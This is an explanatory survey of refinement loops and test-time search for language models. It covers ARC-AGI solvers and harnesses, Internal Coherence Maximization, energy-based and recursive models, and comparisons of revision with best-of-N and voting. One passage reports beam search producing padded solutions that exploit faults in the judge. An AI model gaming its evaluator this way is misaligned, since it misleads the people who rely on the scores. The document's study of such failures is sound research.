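The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the puzzles and runs a yearly competition. Its review of the 2025 competition called the refinement loop, which repeatedly turns one program into another guided by a feedback signal, the central theme of the year's progress (ARC Prize, 2025). Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built a refinement loop that writes many candidate rules for a puzzle, checks them against the demonstration pairs, and uses the results to write better rules until one reproduces every pair.

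Berman's system writes its rules in plain language. A computer can't run a sentence such as "color the tallest bar red", so a model has to apply it to each grid. Plain language makes vague or visual ideas easy to express, but a mismatch may mean either that the rule is wrong or that the model misapplied it. Pang's system writes Python, which a computer runs exactly, so a mismatch always means the program is wrong. The system also builds a library of useful code as it works. If the library already has a function that finds and measures the bars in a grid, the rule for the tallest bar takes only a line or two.

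SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also changes the model's weights, training the model on records of its own searches so that later searches begin with better proposals. Failed programs are useful too, because each one correctly solves a different puzzle. For example, pairing the leftmost-bar program with the grids it produced gives a valid new puzzle with a known answer. These labels are correct by construction, unlike DeepSeek's automatic labels for proofs. ARC Prize credits SOAR with up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easier version of the puzzles, without human-written solutions.

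The Foundation also uses the term for systems that don't revise a written rule, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, which updates an internal numerical state. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, trained a model further on each puzzle's examples.

Comparing scores requires knowing which puzzles each system was tested on. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, has a public set, a semi-private set of 120 puzzles, and a fully private set of 120 for final scoring. The Foundation hasn't published the semi-private puzzles, but it has sent them to AI companies' servers while testing their models, and Chollet and colleagues warn that they carry some risk of leaking. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, at $0.20 per puzzle.

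A refinement loop built by the startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, a result the Foundation verified on hidden puzzles. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle, or roughly $131 in extra spending for each additional puzzle solved. According to Poetiq, the same method brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score at about $60 per puzzle. With Gemini, the loop cost 38 times as much as the model alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising and how much from making more attempts.

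Later that month, Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is for the public set, so some of the rise from 54% may come from easier or more familiar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2026

The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results, gives a top score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, almost four times the 2025 winner's. Yi-Chia Chen won, competing as Fields Model, and three other teams also passed the 85% threshold for the Foundation's bonus prize. Under ARC Prize rules, competitors must publish their code, and their systems run without internet access, so none of the winners could call a commercial model.

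Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes building one of the top-ranked open systems on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available 176-billion-parameter model that had to be compressed heavily to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing programs in its own workspace and testing them on the examples. A separate refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, reflects the semi-private puzzles despite its name. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, so the score isn't evidence for the refiner in particular.

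Commercial models have improved just as quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2, all far above what Poetiq's harness achieved with Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation had predicted in 2025 that refinement would move from outside harnesses into the commercial systems. Signs of this had already appeared in the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, detected that a proposed solution broke one of a puzzle's constraints and searched for another. But more checking isn't always useful. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to reach the same answer.

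Familiarity with the puzzles may also have raised the scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colors. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. Training on thousands of these puzzles would help a model predict which rules their designers tend to use, but would be of little help with data from another source.

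### Discovering the rules of a game

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the puzzles are games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of legal moves, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people new to the game, and a perfect score means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The observations now come from the agent's own moves, so it can gather more data when its current theory doesn't fit what it has seen.

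Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that has a model treat each game as a physicist might:

1. Decide which groups of cells are objects, and which of their properties to keep track of.
2. Write a program that predicts how each move changes those objects.
3. Run the program on the recorded history of the game, and revise it where its predictions differ from what happened.
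4. Use the program to look for a sequence of moves that should work, make those moves in the real game, and add the results to the history.

Suppose a key might open a door or only a chest. If the program includes the rule that the key opens the door, the model can try out a whole route in the program without making any real moves. This matters because only moves in the real game count towards the score. If the door then stays shut in the real game, that observation goes into the history, and the next version of the program has to account for it.

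With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model in the standard setup. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, used a stronger model or setting to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. This inflates the figures somewhat, because an agent facing a new game wouldn't normally get a second run. The reruns are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%, though.

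Strong models can also come up with much of this method themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for each game when a harness let it run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and one for the patrols' movements. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what it observed.

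The Foundation's own tests use semi-private games and two simpler harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. The difference between the two can be larger than the difference between leading models. These are the best scores in percent, as reported by ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and by Faisal and the Foundation's results page for the others:

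| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the first column and third in the second. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on how long it reasoned before each move. It scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at the low one. With the provider adapter, it scored 98.6% and 98.0% at the same two settings.

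OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

This may be because an agent testing theories needs a record of the ones it has rejected. Without that record, it may retry an idea that failed 50 moves earlier. Frieder's system keeps the record in files that list confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, scored 72.56%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers for a method that gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

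### When several rules fit every example

The loop in the small puzzle stopped as soon as the tallest-bar rule matched both examples. Two other rules match them equally well. One colors any bar that touches the top edge, and the other colors every bar except the shortest. With only two bars in each example, the tallest bar is always the one that isn't the shortest. The test grid has three:

```
test input     tallest bar     all but the shortest
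5 0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0 0       2 0 0 0 0
5 0 5 0 0      2 0 5 0 0       2 0 2 0 0
5 0 5 0 5      2 0 5 0 5       2 0 2 0 5
```

All three rules have a perfect $\hat{V}$, so the harness has no mismatch left to report, and more revision can't determine which output is right.

ARC allows two attempts, so the solver can submit both grids. When there are more than two possible outputs, a system can run all the matching programs on the test input and count how many produce each grid. In this example, the top-edge and tallest-bar rules produce the same grid, which wins by two votes to one. The vote is weaker evidence if one model wrote all the programs, because the model may have overlooked the same possibility every time.

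Another option is to prefer the simplest rule. The minimum description length principle makes this precise by choosing the rule that minimizes

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $L(D \mid h)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the outputs once the rule is known. The second term is zero for a rule that reproduces every output exactly. In the small puzzle, simply listing the 24 output cells would take about 80 bits, because each has ten possible colors and $24 \log_2 10 \approx 79.7$. A program that contains a stored copy of both outputs matches the examples perfectly, but it has to be at least about that long and gives no guidance on a new grid. A short general rule beats it.

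Simplicity helps less in choosing between "the tallest bar" and "all but the shortest", because the two rules are about equally long. Which one is shorter also depends on the language they are written in. If a library like Pang's already contains a function called `tallest`, the first rule becomes shorter than the second, even though the puzzle is the same. Choosing the shorter program therefore partly favors ideas that were useful before.

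*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system built on this principle without a neural network. The system searches for the programs that best compress the examples and keeps a distribution of likely answers. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, which is impressive for the cost but far below the leading systems of 2026. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

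If two programs match a game's history but predict different results for some move, the agent can often make that move and discard the program that was wrong. An agent with the bar rules could build a third bar and see what happens. The static puzzles don't allow such experiments, so the solver has to rely on its sense of which rules are likely.

### What held-out examples can guarantee

If there are plenty of examples, the harness can hide some from the generator and then test the generator's programs on them. LLM-PV, a propose-and-verify method, has a language model propose programs and selects the one that does best on held-out data. This makes it possible to calculate the chance of accepting a bad program without knowing how the model came up with it.

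Suppose a program gives the wrong output for at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The probability that it passes $m$ randomly chosen held-out examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the model proposes $k$ programs, the probability that any program this bad passes all of them is at most

$$k\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If 100 proposed programs each have an error rate of at least 10%, the probability that any of them passes all 88 held-out examples is below 1%. With 1,000 programs, the same guarantee requires only 22 more examples, so a wide search is practical when data are plentiful.

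A typical ARC puzzle has three examples. Even if all three could be held out, the bound for the same 100 programs would be 73, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Holding out one example from the small puzzle wouldn't distinguish between the bar rules either, because they all match both examples.

The guarantee also holds only if the programs don't depend on the held-out examples. If the harness reports a mismatch on a held-out example and the generator uses it to write a new program, the new program is partly fitted to that example. The loop can still use the mismatch as feedback, but it then needs fresh examples for the final test.

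New inputs must also come from the same source as the held-out ones. This is often not true in games, where later levels may introduce objects the agent has never seen. In the maze game that GPT-6 Astra played, a program that contained only the navigation rules could have matched every move recorded in an empty corridor and still failed when the first patrol appeared.

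## Can the loop run on internal scores instead of written critiques?

A harness that runs programs on ARC puzzles uses the puzzle data to find errors. Loops without such data usually rely on a written critique, which helps only if the judge describes the fault well and the generator responds well to the description. Some researchers have tried to avoid written critiques by having the model compute a number as the approximated target, or by training the model to correct itself.

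### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) judges many answers together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. They give it a collection of claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and no correct answers. The candidate is a whole set of True and False labels, and its score depends on how well the model can guess each label after reading all the others:

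$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $D$ is the labeled set. If the labels mark correct solutions True, a model that can do some arithmetic can infer the pattern and predict the next label, but random labels have no pattern to infer.

Labeling every claim True would also be very predictable, so the full score subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

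$$U(D) = w\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

Two solutions to one problem can't both be True if their final answers differ. When the task is to compare two replies, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be True. The weight $w$ balances the two terms, and Wen and colleagues started it at 50.

With 2,560 claims there are $2^{2560}$ possible labelings, far too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

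1. Choose a few claims (typically eight), label them at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favoring unlabeled ones with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label. The search can also return to a labeled claim, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and choose the one with the highest $U$.
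5. Keep the new labeling if $U$ has risen. If it has fallen, keep the new labeling with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in $U$ and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search continues.
6. Return to step 2.

Accepting some changes that lower $U$ helps the search leave a labeling that scores higher than its close neighbors but isn't the best available. At the published settings, a change that lowers $U$ by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted in the first round and about a 1% chance in the 2,560th.

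Wen and colleagues then used the labels to prompt or fine-tune the model and tested it on new claims. On grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, ICM's labels worked as well as correct ones. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they worked better than human labels. But only one person had labeled each Alpaca training example, while the test answers came from a majority of four people, so ICM beat individual annotators rather than a careful panel. On guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

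The method also produced a reward model for a chat assistant. That model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted sets of correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the corrupted sets worked much less well. The models' tolerance for some wrong labels therefore doesn't fully explain ICM's results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes may be systematic, which would make them easy for the model to learn.

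### Bad starting labels and missing concepts

ICM recovers surprisingly well from bad starting labels, as long as there are few of them. Wen and colleagues compared correct, random and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search could relabel those claims later.

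In preliminary experiments, however, the search often got stuck in a poor labeling when it began with a label for every claim, whether those labels were random or the model's own unaided guesses. A plausible reason is that each new label then has to fit thousands of existing ones, many of them wrong. Starting from the model's guesses is the closest match to an ordinary self-critique loop, which begins with a complete first draft.

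In ICM's usual procedure, the starting labels can't supply a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in its score could indicate that the experimenters preferred poems that mentioned the sun.

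*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation based on description length, the principle that favored short programs for the ARC puzzles. It equates the coherence of a set of answers with how briefly one can describe them, using the pretrained model's probabilities as the code. Pretraining gives some concepts short descriptions, much as a ready-made `tallest` function shortened one of the bar rules, and truth is probably one of those concepts. A preference for poems about the sun is a much less likely meaning of "better". The paper also points out that the full procedure isn't really unsupervised, because the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of human text.

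Wen and colleagues had already run ICM on models as large as Llama 3.1 70B. In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested whether simpler methods could replace its elaborate search. In one of these methods, bootstrapping, the model labels the claims, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt as examples. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

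Training on the model's own labels also matched training on correct labels only when the training set was small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels worked better. Their explanation is that a larger training run with correct labels teaches the model something new, while its own labels can only draw out what it has already learned.

### Moving downhill on a learned score

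ICM has to try a label and check whether the score improves. If the candidate consists of numbers that can change by small amounts, calculus can be used to compute which changes improve the score. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) presents language and image models that work this way. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, predicts the next token in one pass. An energy-based transformer takes the preceding text $x$ and a candidate prediction $\hat{y}$, and outputs one number, the energy $E_\theta(x,\hat{y})$, which is low when the two fit together well.

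The network is therefore a judge, and it needs no separate generator. It starts with a random candidate and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy:

$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - s\,\nabla_{\hat{y}} E_\theta(x, \hat{y}_i).$$

The gradient, $\nabla_{\hat{y}} E_\theta$, points in the direction that raises energy fastest, and $s$ is the step size. For text, the candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token, so the model runs a new descent for every token it generates.

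Suppose, as an invented example, that the candidate is a single number and the learned energy for some question is $(\hat{y}-3)^2$. The slope is then $2(\hat{y}-3)$. With a step size of 0.25 and a random start at $-1$, the first two steps are:

$$\hat{y}_1 = -1 - 0.25\times(-8) = 1, \qquad \hat{y}_2 = 1 - 0.25\times(-4) = 2.$$

The energy falls from 16 to 4 and then to 1. Further steps would bring the candidate closer to 3 even if the correct answer were 5, because the descent follows only the learned energy. Training is supposed to put the lowest point of that energy at the correct answer. It runs the whole descent, compares the final prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights so that the same descent would end closer to that token.

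A real energy landscape can have several valleys, and a descent may stop in a shallow one. Gladstone and colleagues used several measures to smooth the landscape and explore more of it:

- They added random noise to each update, which takes the candidate through regions that a direct descent would miss.
- They varied the step size and the number of steps, so the model learned from many different routes.
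- They used a replay buffer, which carries candidates over from earlier descents to simulate longer ones.
- When answering, the model can also start from several random candidates and keep the result with the lowest energy. This is best-of-N with the model as its own judge.

They tested the training measures by removing one at a time. The table shows how much extra computation at answering time improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a test of matching brackets:

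| Training | More steps (% improvement) | More steps, keeping the best of several candidates (% improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.5 | 0.2 |

Varying the step size was essential. Noise and the replay buffer made a single descent less useful, but helped slightly when the model could choose among several descents. None of these measures guarantees that the model finds the lowest valley. Energy-based transformers also had trouble when many outputs would be acceptable, such as when generating a picture of a given type of object. Gladstone and colleagues think this is because training favors a landscape with a single valley.

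The largest of these models had 800 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. Most couldn't reach high accuracy on the reasoning tests, so the results are in perplexity, where lower is better. An energy-based model did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer on text like its training data (33.4 against 31.4), but better on three of four other tests, including grade-school mathematics (43.3 against 49.6).

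Extra computation improved the energy-based models' performance by up to 29%, while the ordinary transformer could not use more computation on a single token. Larger models get around this limit by writing out their reasoning. The models in this test were too small to benefit from that, so the experiment does not show whether descent would beat written reasoning.

*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the energy approach to general language modeling. Its models first adjust a hidden state to lower its energy, then generate tokens from the improved state. They beat GPT-style models on most of 26 tasks. However, the adjustment happens before the model writes anything, so it improves the state behind the answer and doesn't revise a candidate.

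NRGPT, another 2026 design, merges the two processes further. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes how NRGPT turns the network's ordinary calculation into a descent, where each pass through a repeated layer is one step.

### Revision without a check

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't compute an energy or write a critique. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, designed it for puzzles such as Sudoku. It keeps the question $x$, a current answer $y$ and a hidden state $z$, which serves as its working notes in numerical form. One small network, $f$, updates both:

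$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z) \quad \text{(once)}.$$

The model runs this sequence three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. A full run therefore uses a two-layer network 336 times.

During training, a program compares the answer with the correct solution after every improvement step and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The model learns to turn a partly wrong grid into a better one. On a new Sudoku, it applies this learned correction repeatedly, and nothing checks the grid against the rules or reports which cells are wrong. The model also has a halting score, trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, but the score is used to save training time by moving on from solved puzzles, not to guide the revisions.

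After training on only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles (and shuffled versions of them), TRM solved 87.4% of a very hard test set, compared with 55.0% for its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It also scored higher than HRM on mazes (85.3% compared with 74.5%) and on ARC-AGI-1 (44.6% compared with 40.3%). TRM has at most 7 million parameters on the tasks where it did best, while HRM has 27 million.

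Accuracy on Sudoku fell to 71.9% when the model kept its answer and notes in a single state. Making the network deeper also lowered accuracy, probably because it memorized the small training set. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that using a tiny network repeatedly avoids this problem, but has no theory to explain why.

HRM works similarly but has two networks, one updating quickly and the other slowly, a design its inventors based on the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts mattered. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which feeds the model's prediction back in for another pass, mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

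The loop helped mainly during training, by improving the model's first answer, so the result is weaker evidence for revision than it looks. ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 passes and then allowed it only one when answering. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass, and extra passes added less.

HRM also receives only an input grid and the puzzle's identification number, without the demonstration pairs. It has to learn the rule for each number during training, so it can't be used on a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data. TRM uses the same kind of identifier on ARC.

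Several of HRM's inventors extended it to language in May 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with a billion parameters for about $1,500. They also changed the usual training method. Their model learned only to produce answers to given questions, and it could read each question in both directions. To separate the effects of these changes from those of the architecture, they trained ordinary transformers of the same size with the same amount of computation:

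| Model and training | Grade-school mathematics (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, usual method | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, new method | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, new method | 84.5 | 56.2 |

On both tests, the new training method contributed more than the recursion, though the recursion still added 8 to 9 points. HRM-Text is also further from a self-critique loop than TRM, which revises a complete Sudoku grid. HRM-Text updates its hidden state a fixed number of times and then writes a token.

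TRM's single shared network didn't scale as well. At 600 million parameters it matched HRM but needed about twice the computation. At a billion parameters, with fewer recursions to keep the computation comparable, its training became unstable and it solved only 67.6% of the grade-school problems. Wang and colleagues didn't test HRM-Text above a billion parameters.

TRM can give only one answer to each question. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a successor called GRAM that learns a range of possible answers. Another successor, Equilibrium Reasoners, trains the updates so that the state stops changing at correct solutions. That would show the loop when to stop, although the state can also settle on a wrong answer.

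### What a number leaves out

The best argument for internal scores is that they can both judge an answer and guide its revision. A written critique usually names a few faults, and the generator must then work out the changes, while an energy gradient gives an adjustment for every number in the candidate. These adjustments can also be small, whereas a language model asked to fix one sentence may rewrite the whole answer and spoil something that was right, as Self-Refine often did in the Game of 24.

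Scores also suit material that is hard to criticize in words, such as images. Gladstone and colleagues' model removed noise from images slightly better than a diffusion model (the usual kind of image generator), using 1% as many passes through the network.

The drawback of internal scores is that they don't give reasons that can be checked. DeepSeek's second judge could read a critique of a proof and check whether the alleged error existed, but an energy of 4.2 doesn't identify an error. In TRM, a person can decode the answer after each step and see how the grid changes, but can't read the reasons for the changes from the hidden state.

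Internal scores also aren't checked against anything outside the model when it answers. Energy-based transformers and TRM are at least trained on real text or correct solutions. ICM never has correct answers for its task, so its labels may be consistent with each other but track the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues tested this risk with several methods that read the model's internal activations and with bootstrapping, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. They took pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems and added a statement that some character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation, which is presumably less salient to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

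Canavan and colleagues asked for labels based on factual accuracy for a set of political statements, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. These methods are meant for tasks where nobody has the correct labels, so a user would have no sign of this error. The scores also didn't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. When the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, the methods were about as confident in their verdicts on the opinions as on the math.

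## How does revising compare with other ways of searching for an answer?

Writing an answer and revising it seven times takes at least as many model calls as writing eight separate answers. Whether revision is worthwhile therefore depends on what other methods could achieve with the same computation.

| Method | What it proposes | What it scores | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N complete, independent answers | Each complete answer | All but the highest-scoring answer |
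| Self-consistency | Several complete, independent answers | Nothing (it counts matching answers) | Every answer except the most common |
| Tree search | Several next steps for each partial answer | Partial answers | Low-scoring partial answers and anything that might have followed from them |
| Revision | A new version of the current answer | The current answer, or nothing | Usually the previous version |
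| Merging | New answers written from several old ones | Often nothing | The old answers |

Best-of-N works for any kind of answer but needs a judge. Self-consistency replaces the judge with a vote, but answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, so it works better for numbers and multiple-choice options than for proofs or programs.

Tree search starts judging before an answer is complete. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, used a common form called beam search. With a budget of 16 candidates and a beam width of four, it works like this:

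1. Write 16 possible first steps.
2. Score each one with a trained judge that estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there.
3. Keep the best four.
4. Write four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and return to step 2.

Judging partial answers saves the computation needed to finish bad ones, but the judge may discard a partial answer that would have turned out right. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that such errors compound, because every later candidate is built from the ones the search kept. Tree search must also be able to return to an earlier point. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) counts steps of written reasoning as reversible, but not turns in a conversation with a user.

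### Eight answers to the same question

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and makes eight independent attempts, all eight fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so at least one is correct 83% of the time. Only a perfect judge would always pick a correct answer when there is one.

Now suppose the model writes one answer and revises it seven times, with a repair rate of 0.20 and a damage rate of 0.05. By the two-rate rule, the last draft is right with probability

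$$0.80 - 0.60\times 0.75^7 \approx 0.72,$$

with no selection step at all.

Each revision has a 20% chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one, the same chance a fresh attempt has of being right. The chain of revisions contains a right answer somewhere 83% of the time, as would the same number of fresh attempts. But the chain usually keeps a right answer once it has one, so there is much less need for a judge to pick it out.

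| Eight answers | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent, perfect judge | 83 |
| Independent, judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 39 |
| Independent, vote, every wrong answer different | 54 |
| Independent, vote, every wrong answer the same | 3 |
| Revision, damage rate 0.05 | 72 |
| Revision, damage rate 0.20 | 49 |
| Revision, damage rate 0.40 | 33 |

The second row assumes that the loop picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all eight if the judge accepts none. Drawing more candidates would hardly help, because only 40% of the accepted answers are right regardless of how many are drawn. To match the 72% from revision, the judge's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to about 2%. In the voting rows, accuracy is higher when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If they are all the same, voting is much less accurate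 than a single attempt.

The comparison favors revision if the loop writes a separate critique before each revision. Such a loop makes 15 calls, and 15 independent answers would include a right one 96% of the time. The comparison also assumes that the model has the same 20% chance on every question. If it instead always solved a fifth of the questions and never solved the rest, extra attempts would add nothing.

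### Comparisons at equal cost

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Accuracy was 83.2% after one round of debate and 83.0% after two, which took nine responses per question. A vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

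Snell and colleagues found stronger evidence for revision in 2024, using a PaLM 2 model they had trained to revise. Its training examples contained only wrong drafts followed by a right one, so none showed it when to leave a draft unchanged, and it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a judge or a vote to choose among all the drafts in a chain. With this selection, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers on competition mathematics.

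The best mix of revising one answer and running separate chains depended on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, the model did best when it used the whole budget to revise one answer, probably because the first draft was already close. On harder questions, it did best with several separate chains, which could try different approaches. By choosing the mix for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers to each question and did not count the computation this required.

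Beam search, a form of tree search, beat best-of-N on moderately hard questions, but on easy ones it got worse as the budget grew. It had started to find answers that exploited faults in the judge, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

Later comparisons also found that no single strategy is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy depends on the generator and the judge as well as the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) reached a similar conclusion with eight open models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*.

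Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, charged every call, including those for judging and critique, in dollars. Their programming test gave five inexpensive models 100 problems each, and the results show how much a poor selection step can cost:

| Method | Correct programs (of 500) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 419 |
| Three answers, the same model chooses | 376 |
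| The same, but keep the first program if the model makes no usable choice | 437 |
| Three answers, keep the one that passes the most public examples | 453 |

The last three rows use the same candidates. Letting the model choose was worse than not searching, mainly because it often failed to return a usable choice. Running the public examples worked best and cost less. On mathematics, where no examples were available, the model's choice (with the same fallback) and a vote performed about equally well, with 186 and 182 correct out of 292.

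Only two of the models had room in their prompts for revision. On 60 mathematics problems, one round of critique and revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 48, while choosing among three answers gave a score of 52. On tasks that involved operating apps, reviewing its work every two steps lowered the model's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%. The model's actions changed the apps, so the loop couldn't simply discard a bad attempt.

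A stronger model may also be a better use of the money. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% of the mathematics problems with one answer each, at about $0.10 per problem. DeepSeek's best result was 86.7% at about $0.18.

### Refine a promising candidate or start again?

A search that has produced several flawed candidates needs a rule for which to revise next and when to abandon them all and write something new. This is an explore-or-exploit problem, like that of a gambler who has found a slot machine that pays fairly well but doesn't know whether another pays better.

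Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, applied this idea to programs that fail some of their tests. In their algorithm, REx, each program is a slot machine, revising it is a pull of the lever, and a win is a new program that passes every test. If a program passes a share $h$ of its tests and $n$ revisions of it have failed, REx represents its chance of leading to a win by the distribution

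$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(1 + Ch,\; 1 + C(1-h) + n\big).$$

The constant $C$ sets how much the test results count. REx draws a random value of $\theta$ for every program, revises the program with the highest draw, and adds the result to the pool. The average of the distribution is

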